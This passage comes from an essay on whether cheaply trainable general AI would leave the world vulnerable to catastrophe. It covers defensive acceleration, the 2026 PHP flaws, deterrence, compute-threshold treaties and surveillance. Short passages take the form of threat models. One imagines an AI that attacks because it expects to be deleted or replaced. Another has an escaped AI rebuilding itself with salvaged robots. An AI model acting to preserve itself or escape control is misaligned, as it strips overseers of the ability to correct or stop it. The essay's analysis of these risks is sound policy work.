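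Nobody knows which order is more likely, because that depends on whether a cheap training method exists and who looks for it. But a plan that relies on several years of preparation fails if AI that is cheap to train comes first. Byrnes adds that expecting helpful AI later is no reason to put off thinking about what it would have to do.

### Strong enough to cause a catastrophe

Byrnes thinks the important question is whether a small AI system is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not whether defenders always have stronger AI. If an AI on a gaming PC can arrange a pandemic, a cleverer AI in a data center doesn't prevent that unless people have already used it to prepare for pandemics. He guesses that one or a few systems as good at science as von Neumann could probably get a new and deadly pathogen made and released.

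However, how capable an AI system must be to devastate the world depends on the world's defenses. A system that could devastate today's world might fail in one with better vaccines and more secure software. So the relative strength of the defenders matters, but only through the defenses they have in place by the time somebody attacks.

Byrnes doubts that other AI systems would keep an uncoordinated world stable. He expects the owners of powerful, obedient AI to act much as people have on gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. Many clever people and powerful institutions could try to stop this research, but most are not trying, a few have tried and failed, and some are making the problem worse.

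This analogy works well for defenses that need agreement, such as a ban, but less well for defenses that people can buy for themselves. A bank has a strong reason to fix its own software and can do so without persuading anyone else. Protection against a pandemic falls in between, since a household can buy an air filter but cannot set up a worldwide system to detect new viruses.

The law would also restrict defenders more than attackers. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) points out that a defensive AI that obeys its owners must act within the law, because its owners are liable for what it does. An attacking AI can spread to any server it breaks into and hire people with stolen money. A private security company can protect its clients' systems but has few rights outside them. The police can usually act only after somebody has broken a law, and only within their own territory.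 An army or security service that acts abroad risks starting a war. Defenders do have some advantages, such as money, public credibility and help from the authorities, and the post leaves the overall balance uncertain.

The post also describes how a layered defense can fail. Each layer may have holes, like a slice of Swiss cheese, but the next layer normally covers them. But if an attacker can win outright through one kind of attack, such as an extremely deadly bioweapon, excellent defenses against every other kind won't help. The post rates biology as strongly favoring the attacker at present, though it calls its ratings speculative.

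*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) gives further reasons why good AI might fail to stop bad AI, including limited resources and people's reluctance to trust even a good system with so much power. Better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society seem unlikely to be enough. The remaining options are extreme. People could forcibly prevent anyone from creating AGI, rely on a friendly AGI that nobody can correct, or build a massive defense system after an AGI has caused a catastrophe. Byrnes thinks none of these is likely to happen.

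### Armoring the sheep

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more hopeful about defense. His *d/acc* (2025), short for "decentralized, democratic, differential defensive acceleration", proposes speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, and preferring those that don't require giving more power to a central authority. Buterin agrees with Bostrom about part of the danger. If technology favors attackers, he says, there is a constant risk that either a catastrophe happens or somebody poses as a protector and stays in charge permanently, so he would try to change the technology.

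Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) criticizes a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In the worse of its two endings, a dominant AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in 2030 and then triggers them, killing nearly everyone. Buterin objects that only the attacker seems to benefit from several years of astonishing progress. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to protect people from such weapons by putting filters and sensors in buildings.

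He roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediately telling infected people to isolate by a factor of 3, and modest improvements to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these make 18, and he puts the total at perhaps 10 to 20. In a population with no immunity, each person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold reduction would bring that down to one or fewer, so outbreaks would die out. A tenfold reduction would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles would still spread, though much more slowly. These factors are guesses, and an engineered disease could be worse than measles.

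Buterin complains that people who discuss the vulnerable world hypothesis often assume the only solution is a dominant power that watches everyone. He says he would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". This is compatible with Bostrom's framework, in which good enough protection closes a vulnerability. Buterin is in effect arguing that AI could be easier to defend against than nuclear weapons.

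Buterin's argument addresses a different threat, though. He wants to show that one dominant AI could not be sure of wiping out humanity. He says a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that was already powerful, but it would not deter somebody who wanted to kill as many people as possible and didn't mind dying. Devastation in Bostrom's sense also takes far less than extinction. An attack that killed a fifth of humanity would be a partial failure in Buterin's scenario but well over Bostrom's threshold. Buterin accepts that a biological war fought with AI would be extremely dangerous, and the biological defenses he describes do not cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones.

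In one way, his argument applies better to general AI that anyone can train than to the scenario he was answering. He thinks defense is unrealistic mainly when one actor gets very far ahead, which is less likely if everyone can train a similar system.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Buterin is most confident about computer security. He expects programmers will eventually use AI to find nearly all the serious bugs in critical software before they release it, leaving few for attackers to exploit. In 2026, AI helped people find two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, allowed an attacker to run code on a server without logging in.

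Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit OpenAI had paid for. Some weeks later, researchers at Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found the flaws independently using models from Google and OpenAI. Pearlman (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that a small group kept the flaws secret for about ten weeks while they changed about 200 files and wrote more than 10,000 lines of new code to repair them.

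On 20 October, reference numbers for the flaws appeared on internet forums, and Calif accidentally published a video of its own working attack. PHP's maintainers released the fixes early, on 21 October, but somebody else already knew about the flaws. Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days earlier, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Attacks became widespread after the release, and Arghire (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

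A fix protected only those who had installed it. Website operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked. Constantin reports that even before the fixes were ready, British and EU cybersecurity agencies advised organizations to take systems offline, and websites went down across the internet. Irei (2026) later asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the cybersecurity industry had overreacted.

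Accounts of the damage differ. On the day of the release, *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reported that one firm tracking the attacks did not yet know how many organizations had been breached. Nine days later, *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) judged that a wave of mass hacking had largely been averted. In early November, the headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) still described the exploit as ravaging servers. Even by that account, the damage fell far short of devastation.

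OpenAI called the episode a "Defender's Window", meaning a period in which AI finds flaws before criminals do. But the defenders did not have better AI than everybody else. Calif said it used only generally available models and no special tools, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. The defenders succeeded mainly because they started looking early and had somebody to report the flaws to, so the episode doesn't support the idea that responsible people will win because they own bigger computers.

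They could have started even earlier. Mihail Kirov, an engineer, wrote Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*. He had audited the same part of PHP in 2024 and reported two problems there. Whittaker explains that people left the bugs unfixed because they thought no one could exploit them. Two years later, three teams independently turned the same defect into a working attack within six weeks. Kirov says the code had not changed but had become easier to examine, which is also true for attackers.

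Software is also easier to repair than most things people need to protect. Once somebody has written a fix, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and it permanently closes that hole on every machine that installs it. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that power grids and water systems can go years or even decades without updates, because they must run without interruption or the company that wrote the software no longer exists. They think engineered diseases are worse, since a pathogen copies itself while people are still developing a cure.

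### What past technology suggests

Some people think history is a reason for optimism about new weapons in general. *The offense defense balance rarely changes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s. A terrorist can now carry more computing power in a pocket than IBM had produced in total up to that time, but cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor become overwhelming. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without any noticeable rise in biological attacks. The rate of death in war has varied a lot since 1400 but shows almost no long-term trend.

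The post's tentative explanation for this is that attackers also need to defend themselves. An invading army must hold the land it takes, and a hacker needs good security. A technology that makes attacking easier may therefore leave the balance of power much as it was. According to the post, this pattern could break beyond some thresholds, but anyone who expects AI to be different needs strong evidence.

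Readers found several weaknesses. The number of people killed in a war may depend mostly on how many losses a country will accept before it gives up, in which case it is a poor measure of whether weapons favor attack or defense. People also avoid putting valuable things online unless they can protect them, so damage on the internet can stay low even if the balance between attack and defense changes. One reader argued that this balance has shifted greatly toward defense. Teams of brilliant people could break the enemy's codes during the Second World War, but today anyone can download encryption that probably no government can break.

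This last example is encouraging because a technology available to everyone made people safer. But the main historical evidence covers much smaller events than those in the VWH. One reader of the post's graph put the war death rate at roughly 1 to 100 per 100,000 people a year, while Bostrom's threshold for devastation is 15,000 per 100,000. This record therefore cannot show what happens when weapons powerful enough to reach that threshold become cheap. If civilization had already collapsed, there would also probably be no such record to study.

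The explanation about attackers also fails for the apocalyptic residual. A group that wants to destroy everything, including itself, has no territory to hold and no reason to protect its own computers after the attack.

Another post, *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, makes a different argument against defensive acceleration. It draws on nearly fifty years of research on war to argue that technologies do not inherently favor attack or defense. Even missile defenses can make nuclear war more likely if they lead one side to think it could strike first and survive the retaliation. The objection does not apply to every defense, since a patch for PHP threatens nobody. It applies better to powerful AI that a government says it will use only for protection, because rivals have no easy way to check.

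### Why deterrence needs a known opponent

Nuclear-armed states have avoided a nuclear war since 1945 without any good defense against missiles. Each knows that others can retaliate if it attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues propose something similar for AI, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state seems about to build an AI that could dominate the others or escape control, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin by spying on it, then secretly corrupt a training run, then attack the power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data center. A government that expects this has little reason to start such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in roughly this situation.

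MAIM depends on states being able to find each other's projects. A huge data center is easy to see from space, and burying one would take three to five times as long as building it normally. But a gaming PC looks the same from outside whether its owner is training a general AI or playing a game, and ten H100s in a rented office would be almost as hard to find. Such a project would be easy to sabotage once found, but the threat of sabotage does not deter people who expect to stay hidden.

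Retaliation after an attack is no more reliable, because AI could make it hard to tell who was responsible. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this could tempt people to attack and lead governments to blame each other. Even correct identification would not deter everyone. Their plan requires dangerous AI to stay in the hands of "rational actors". They say states must limit what terrorists and other rogue actors can do, because such people are less predictable. So they do not expect deterrence to work if anyone can train a general AI. States could still threaten other states that failed to control their own citizens, but that would require much stronger policing than exists now.

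An escaped AI might have a different reason not to destroy civilization. It might need people to run power stations and make computer chips, and would not survive without them. Byrnes points out that this restraint is weaker if an AI can run on cheap hardware. He imagines an AI left with one server, one solar cell and one robot body, which builds a second robot from salvaged car parts, then a third and a fourth. This would be implausible if controlling each robot took 10,000 high-end graphics cards, but if it took only one, the AI would need people much less.

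*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that an AI might attack even when it would probably lose. If it cared about surviving and expected its developers to delete or replace it soon, it might prefer a small chance of success to none. It might also overestimate its chances.

Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a world where every AI obeys its owner, but the first owner to attack probably wins. The attacker's AI could build self-copying factories underground, or even far from Earth if necessary. Better network security would not help, because the AI could stay off other people's networks until it was ready. Herd thinks explosions are easier to cause than to prevent, so once the AI had a strong enough weapon, the other owners might have no time to respond.

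Herd cites conditions that the writer Eli Tyre gives for this kind of conflict, and Herd's argument could fail if they are not met. The decisive weapon must favor either the attacker or whoever has the more intelligent AI, and an attacker must be able to develop it cheaply or quietly. If self-copying factories are slow, expensive or easy to detect, other owners would have time to combine against the attacker, and together they might have far more computing power. Herd gives reasons to think that the conditions hold, but no evidence about how quickly such factories could grow.

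After discussing the post with readers, Herd concluded that the first people to control AGI would probably try to stop others from getting it, even at considerable risk. A weak early system might have to do this by sabotaging rival projects and then monitoring everyone, which could lead to nuclear war. He hopes that governments will instead agree to a worldwide halt, use their AI to enforce it and share the benefits. That might work, but the world would then be coordinated, so it would be a form of what Bostrom calls stabilization rather than a case of AI keeping an uncoordinated world stable.

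### The odds of lasting

A world can survive for a long time with a dangerous technology if the danger keeps shrinking, but a constant yearly risk, however small, makes devastation almost certain in the end. If widely held general AI brought a 5 per cent chance of devastation every year, the chance of avoiding it would be about 60 per cent over ten years (0.95¹⁰) and about 8 per cent over fifty (0.95⁵⁰).

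Now suppose that the risk starts at 5 per cent a year but falls steadily, halving every five years as defenses improve. The total risk over all future years is then finite. If r is the yearly risk at the start and H is the number of years it takes to halve, the chance of never suffering devastation is approximately:

e^(−r × H / ln 2)

With r = 0.05 and H = 5, this comes to about 70 per cent.

| How the yearly risk changes from 5% | Chance of surviving 10 years | 50 years | For all time |
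|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 60% | 8% | 0% |
| Halves every 20 years | 66% | 30% | 24% |
| Halves every 10 years | 70% | 50% | 49% |
| Halves every 5 years | 76% | 70% | 70% |
| Halves every 2 years | 87% | 87% | 87% |

The rows differ little over the first ten years, so a decade without a disaster would be weak evidence that the world was safe. People would learn more by watching whether known weaknesses were disappearing. The risk must also keep falling, because if it levelled off at 0.5 per cent a year, civilization would have only about a 61 per cent chance of surviving each further century.

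The VWH says that devastation becomes extremely likely in the default condition. If the risk stayed at 5 per cent a year, a figure used only as an illustration, the chance of devastation within fifty years would be about 92 per cent, which fits that description. If the risk halved every five years, the chance of devastation ever happening would be about 30 per cent. That would be a terrible gamble, but the world would not be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense. Whether general AI is comparable to easy nukes therefore depends on whether defensive AI can close the vulnerability, and how soon.

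Growth in the number of owners would work against this. With 50,000 owners, a yearly risk of 5 per cent means that each has about a one in a million chance of causing devastation in a given year. If that chance halved every five years and the number of owners doubled over the same period, the total risk would stay the same. If the number of owners rose to 100 million, each owner's chance would have to fall 2,000-fold to keep the total at 5 per cent. That would take about eleven halvings, or 55 years at the same rate.

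Making each owner safer is therefore a slow way to close the vulnerability. A defense that works against everyone depends less on the number of owners. For example, a server with the PHP fix is protected from that attack whether 50,000 people might try it or 100 million. But more owners means more people searching for flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

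## Restricting the algorithm or the chips

If defenses cannot keep up with a growing number of owners, the alternative is to keep the number small. Restricting technology, the first of Bostrom's routes to stabilization, could do this. He thinks a general halt to invention is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, because civilization would stagnate forever. But he does see a case for stopping particular lines of work. His example is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium. It could let people make bomb material with less energy and in smaller plants, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly justify that risk.

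Enrichment matters because fissile material is the scarce ingredient of a bomb. Governments can guard it and watch the few plants that produce it. The scarce ingredient of general AI depends on how much computing power training takes. If training takes a data center, chips are scarce, and governments can try to control who has them. If Byrnes is right that a few chips are enough, almost any firm could get the hardware and would lack only the algorithm. Governments would then have to control knowledge, as they tried in Szilard's story.

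### Research that anyone can publish

The knowledge needed to build general AI would probably come from researchers who experiment with toy models and post their papers and code online. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes calls regulating this activity "a hell of an ask". He thinks it is so unlikely to happen that discussing it is a waste of time, even if it would be a good idea. Regulation would be hard because the work needs no license or special equipment and looks like thousands of harmless projects. A regulator would also have to recognize the dangerous idea before anyone had shown that it worked.

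Szilard's dilemma applies here too. Someone who suspected that an approach was close to the brain's algorithm could ask colleagues to stop publishing on it, but explaining which approach and why would tell them where to look. When Szilard asked physicists in early 1939 to keep quiet about chain reactions, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. American physicists did hold back papers on fission from 1940, but there were few of them, many knew each other, and Europe was at war.

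Byrnes also complains that campaigns against AI may be helping the wrong people. Most of these campaigns are about large language models, so researchers who want to replace language models can present themselves as allies. He imagines them telling the Pause AI movement that they don't like language models either, so everyone must be on the same team. That would be easy for them, since he thinks they already present their work as a contribution to safety.

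That is one person's impression of a small field, and Byrnes doesn't show that any campaign has brought these researchers money or recruits. If general AI does come from language models, the campaigns have the right target. He still supports public education about the risks when it isn't tied to language models, though he expects it to delay general AI only slightly.

### The cryptographic findings of 2026

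In 2026 the US government and several AI companies tried to keep some dangerous mathematics secret. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that they had been in private talks since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-making and code-breaking agency, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal it.

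The secret held for months. On 2 December the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

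The statement did not mention a pause, and on 6 December VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had agreed to one. The next day *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reported, citing Reuters, that all three had paused. By then the NSA was considering formal rules, which might require security clearances for sensitive work and let the government see findings first. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reported that the agency was also considering ways to make it harder for commercial AI users to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts think controls on research would harm national security.

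Some of this closely resembles Bostrom's story. Two companies made similar discoveries independently, so silence by either one would not have been enough. The government could not persuade people to replace the weak cryptography without hinting that someone had found a problem, which also alerted rivals that there was something to find. The general idea was public even earlier. On 9 September, while the findings were still secret, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned that AI-generated mathematics might break the encryption behind private messages and web browsing.

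But secrecy could help here, because a replacement for the weak cryptography already exists and every month of silence gives more people time to switch. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. Nothing comparable exists to protect the world from a cheap way of training general AI. The people who knew the secret also worked for a few companies that were already talking to the government, and they had made their discoveries while testing unreleased models. A student who found a better learning algorithm on a university computer might have nobody to report it to and no reason to think it was dangerous.

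Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, objects to slowing this research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use. She distinguishes this from slowing discovery itself. People trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried hard to break it and failed. She also thinks nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of AI laboratories, so slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making them. (She has a commercial interest in the subject, as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products.)

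The argument about testing doesn't carry over to general AI, because finding a weakness in a code allows people to repair or replace it, while finding Byrnes's algorithm would create the danger. Her doubts about containment apply even more strongly to general AI, because a discovery that needs only modest hardware could happen in far more places.

### Compute thresholds and chip controls

One advantage of controlling hardware is that nobody needs to keep a secret. Some laws already apply to AI models based on their training compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their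 developers must report serious safety incidents, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Neither law prohibits large training runs.

The worked example's training run uses about 6×10²² FLOP, roughly 1/160 of the European threshold and 1/1,600 of California's. It is even below 10²³ FLOP, the European Commission's rough guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose. Legislators chose these numbers with large language models in mind, and a different kind of AI might need far less compute for the same abilities. Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues more broadly that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly.

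Governments could instead monitor the giant data centers where large training runs happen. Byrnes thinks it is probably better if they know where these centers are and what code is running there, but calls this "only marginally helpful" if tens of thousands of actors can train a superintelligence elsewhere.

American chip controls have a similar gap. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. These companies had been using chips abroad that they could not import. The rule does not cover an American start-up with ten H100s in its office, or a gaming card that somebody already owns.

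Restricting chips could still slow the spread of general AI through downloaded weights, since the best open-weight models are Chinese. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips.

Too many capable gaming cards are already in people's homes for anyone to collect them. Steam, the largest online store for PC games, reported 132 million monthly users in 2021, and in its surveys from late 2024 about 1 per cent of users' computers had an RTX 4090. That suggests, very roughly, more than a million of these cards, without counting other powerful cards. In principle, 1,000 RTX 4090s could finish the run in the worked example in nine days. Byrnes expects that when general AI arrives, the world will already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions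 of human-level systems at human speed.

Linking 1,000 gaming cards would be awkward, so many people would probably rent computing power instead, and governments could regulate the companies that rent it out. Bostrom proposes a similar arrangement for biology, in which a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order and people would not be allowed to buy their own synthesis machines. Cloud companies could check who was renting hundreds of chips and what for. But these checks would not affect a firm that bought ten H100s, unless governments also restricted sales.

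### A treaty that reaches small clusters

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It drafts a treaty in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

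The 2025 draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. The table compares the treaty's thresholds with existing ones.

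| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Compared with a run of 6×10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| California's law | 10²⁶ | 1,600 times higher |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 160 times higher |
| Proposed treaty: ban | 10²⁴ | 16 times higher |
| EU guide to general-purpose models | 10²³ | 1.6 times higher |
| Proposed treaty: approval needed | 10²² | 6 times lower |

The worked example's run would therefore need approval, which inspectors could not give to a method that was not on the list. A cluster of 1,000 RTX 4090s would have to be in a declared facility, since about 53 of them have as much memory as 16 H100s, the limit for undeclared clusters. The ten H100s that Byrnes expects researchers to use are under that limit. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so they would need about six weeks for 6×10²². Such a run would be illegal,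 but chip monitoring wouldn't reveal it, so inspectors might never learn of it. With Byrnes's further 100-fold reduction in compute, the run would fall below 10²² FLOP and need no approval.

A stricter limit on clusters would be very hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and say finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. New chips are easier to track, because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones.

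The draft also restricts research, because limits on hardware alone would not last. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, the limit of 16 H100s would have to shrink to less than one after three years to stay as strict. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be morally undesirable to try. They also worry about sudden advances that give little warning, and about entirely different kinds of AI that need much less compute. They accept that the treaty "would not be robust" if one of these succeeded.

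The research limits would cover methods that greatly reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI, ways of training it across scattered machines, and better AI chips. Governments would have to prevent this research and could not fund it, teach it or allow its publication. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. The limits would apply to any kind of AI that might lead to superintelligence, so in principle they would cover Byrnes's toy-model researchers.

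Scher and colleagues point to precedents for such secrecy. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen came up with it. This kind of secrecy has a mixed record. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The United States also treated cryptography as a weapon under its export rules until 1996, and strong encryption spread around the world anyway.

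The drafters think enforcement is feasible partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research. Governments would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. This could work reasonably well for people who build large language models, since most of them have known employers. It is less likely to work for an undiscovered algorithm, because the person who finds it might be a neuroscientist or a student whom no government was monitoring.

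Since the draft appeared, it has also become more plausible that AI could do research. The drafters wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. But testing unreleased models in 2026 led to cryptographic findings, so inspectors might also need to check what people ask existing models to do. AI models were still poor at inventing training methods when Epoch AI tested them in October 2026, so such checks may not be urgent yet.

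Some critics would prefer to build defenses and adapt, as Buterin proposes. Scher and colleagues reply that some AI-enabled weapons will probably be cheap to use and infeasible to defend against, and that attackers may have a temporary advantage even where defenders would eventually win. Others fear that the treaty would help authoritarian governments. The drafters acknowledge this danger but think the current course is worse, because a private company that built an obedient superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivaled power. That reply is much weaker if general AI is cheap, because power would be less concentrated to begin with and enforcing the treaty would intrude on many more people.

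The treaty would also have to take effect before anyone released the weights of a dangerous model. It would limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, but the fine-tuning of Kimi K3.1 Pro described earlier would take about 6×10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1,600 times less. Scher and colleagues concede that governments cannot stop people from using weights that are already public. In late 2025, they believed the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but said the political will did not exist.

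### What delay buys

Even restrictions that eventually fail can be worth having if people use the delay well. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. This can make sense even if people will eventually develop every possible technology, because the order still matters. Ideally the protection comes before the danger, or at least soon after.

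Restricting the algorithm does not depend entirely on governments, since researchers can choose what to work on and funders can choose what to pay for. On Byrnes's account of general AI, the most valuable protective work would be to find a reward function that makes a brain-like AI care about people, and the most dangerous work would be to find the brain's learning algorithm before that reward function. For this reason, Byrnes wants general AI to arrive later. He says researchers are making progress on safety but are nowhere near ready, and that they need to do the safety work far in advance.

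The benefit of a restriction depends on how long it delays the technology. In the earlier example, widely held general AI carries a 5 per cent yearly risk of devastation, which halves every five years as defenses improve. The chance that devastation ever happens is about 30 per cent. If a restriction delays the technology by five years and defenses improve at the same rate in the meantime, the yearly risk starts at 2.5 per cent and the overall chance falls to about 17 per cent. A six-week delay would reduce the original 30 per cent by less than half a percentage point.

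This assumes that people can improve their defenses before they face the threat. They can clean the air in buildings and repair old software without waiting for general AI. But if chip sales continue while the algorithm is delayed, more people will have suitable hardware when somebody publishes it. A long delay could therefore make the danger spread faster once it arrived, and whether that outweighed the better defenses would depend on how much people had prepared. Bostrom also warns that differential development is not enough by itself if destruction still has the advantage once the technology is mature.

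### Pacing the large companies

Some people in the AI industry called for a slower pace in 2026. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies, and to let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

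Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

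The US government may already be slowing the release of some AI models. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. This gives officials some influence over a company that builds a giant model, but none over a small group whose work they don't know about.

If the danger comes from such a group, pacing the large companies could make things slightly worse, because the group would not slow down and defenders would have weaker AI when the new kind appeared. The same could happen with open-weight models. The best one was only 93 days behind the leading closed models in early December, so a wait of up to 90 days in each generation could use up much of that lead. However, open-model developers who learn from the leaders' outputs would probably slow down as well.

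Pacing would help more in two scenarios. The first is that, as Greenblatt expects, people make any new method work on very large clusters before they can run it with little compute. If he is right, a law for large companies would apply while the method still needed those clusters. The second is that a large company's AI might discover the algorithm that needs little compute. The 2026 proposals suit this case better than they suit Byrnes's, because they would slow the use of AI to develop AI and put evaluators where they might notice the discovery. The company could then keep the method secret, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their cryptographic findings, until someone elsewhere had the same idea.

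## Surveillance and global governance

Restricting the algorithm or the chips would leave the rest of the world order as it is. Bostrom thinks far stronger policing and global governance could stabilize that order in general, but they would also change it a great deal. General AI that anyone could train might call for both, because developers would be hard to watch and some governments would have reasons not to watch them.

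### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom imagines a system called the High-tech Panopticon, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know when a guard is looking. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the feed and can ask the wearer to explain, or send the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and cars. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Software and people also monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind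 readers of all the ways such a system could be used.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the price per person were about $140 a year. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is a price he thinks technology may soon reach, not an estimate of the cost in 2019. He thinks the system could save money at that price, because many kinds of crime would almost disappear, along with much of the spending on police, courts and prisons.

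Bostrom sees two ways people might come to accept universal surveillance. Society could drift into it because each addition is convenient for somebody, or a disaster could frighten governments into a crash program. In his thought experiment where nuclear weapons are easy to make, he expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A milder version of the surveillance would tag only people on a long list of possible dangers.

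The tag would work better against easy nukes than against general AI because it monitors people. Somebody has to assemble the glass, metal and battery of a nuke by hand, but an AI agent could write and run the code that trains another AI without anyone in the room. Bostrom says that the authorities would not need to crack encryption, since the cameras would record everything people typed and had on their screens. But the cameras would miss code that never appeared on a screen. A system that could reliably prevent unlicensed training would have to monitor computers as well.

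### Catching someone who trains a general AI at home

According to Bostrom, whether the police can intercept a dangerous act depends on how long it takes, how observable it is and whether they can tell it apart from acts they don't want to prohibit. A bomb made of glass and a battery would be quick to build, but nobody would have an innocent reason to build one, whereas training a general AI would take much longer but look like ordinary computing.

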